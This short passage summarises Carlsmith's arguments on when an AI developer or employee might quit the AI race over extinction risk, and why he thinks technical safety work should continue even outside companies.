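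Carlsmith notes that a developer might drop out of the race even if its rivals continue, either because it is unacceptable to help destroy humanity even if someone else will do it, or because the developer wants to act as it hopes everyone in its position would. An employee can resign for the same reasons, and a 10% risk of extinction could be enough even if resigning changes nothing. Carlsmith disagrees with campaigners who want the safety community to give up technical work almost entirely. A researcher who leaves a company can still do that work elsewhere and publish it for every developer to use.
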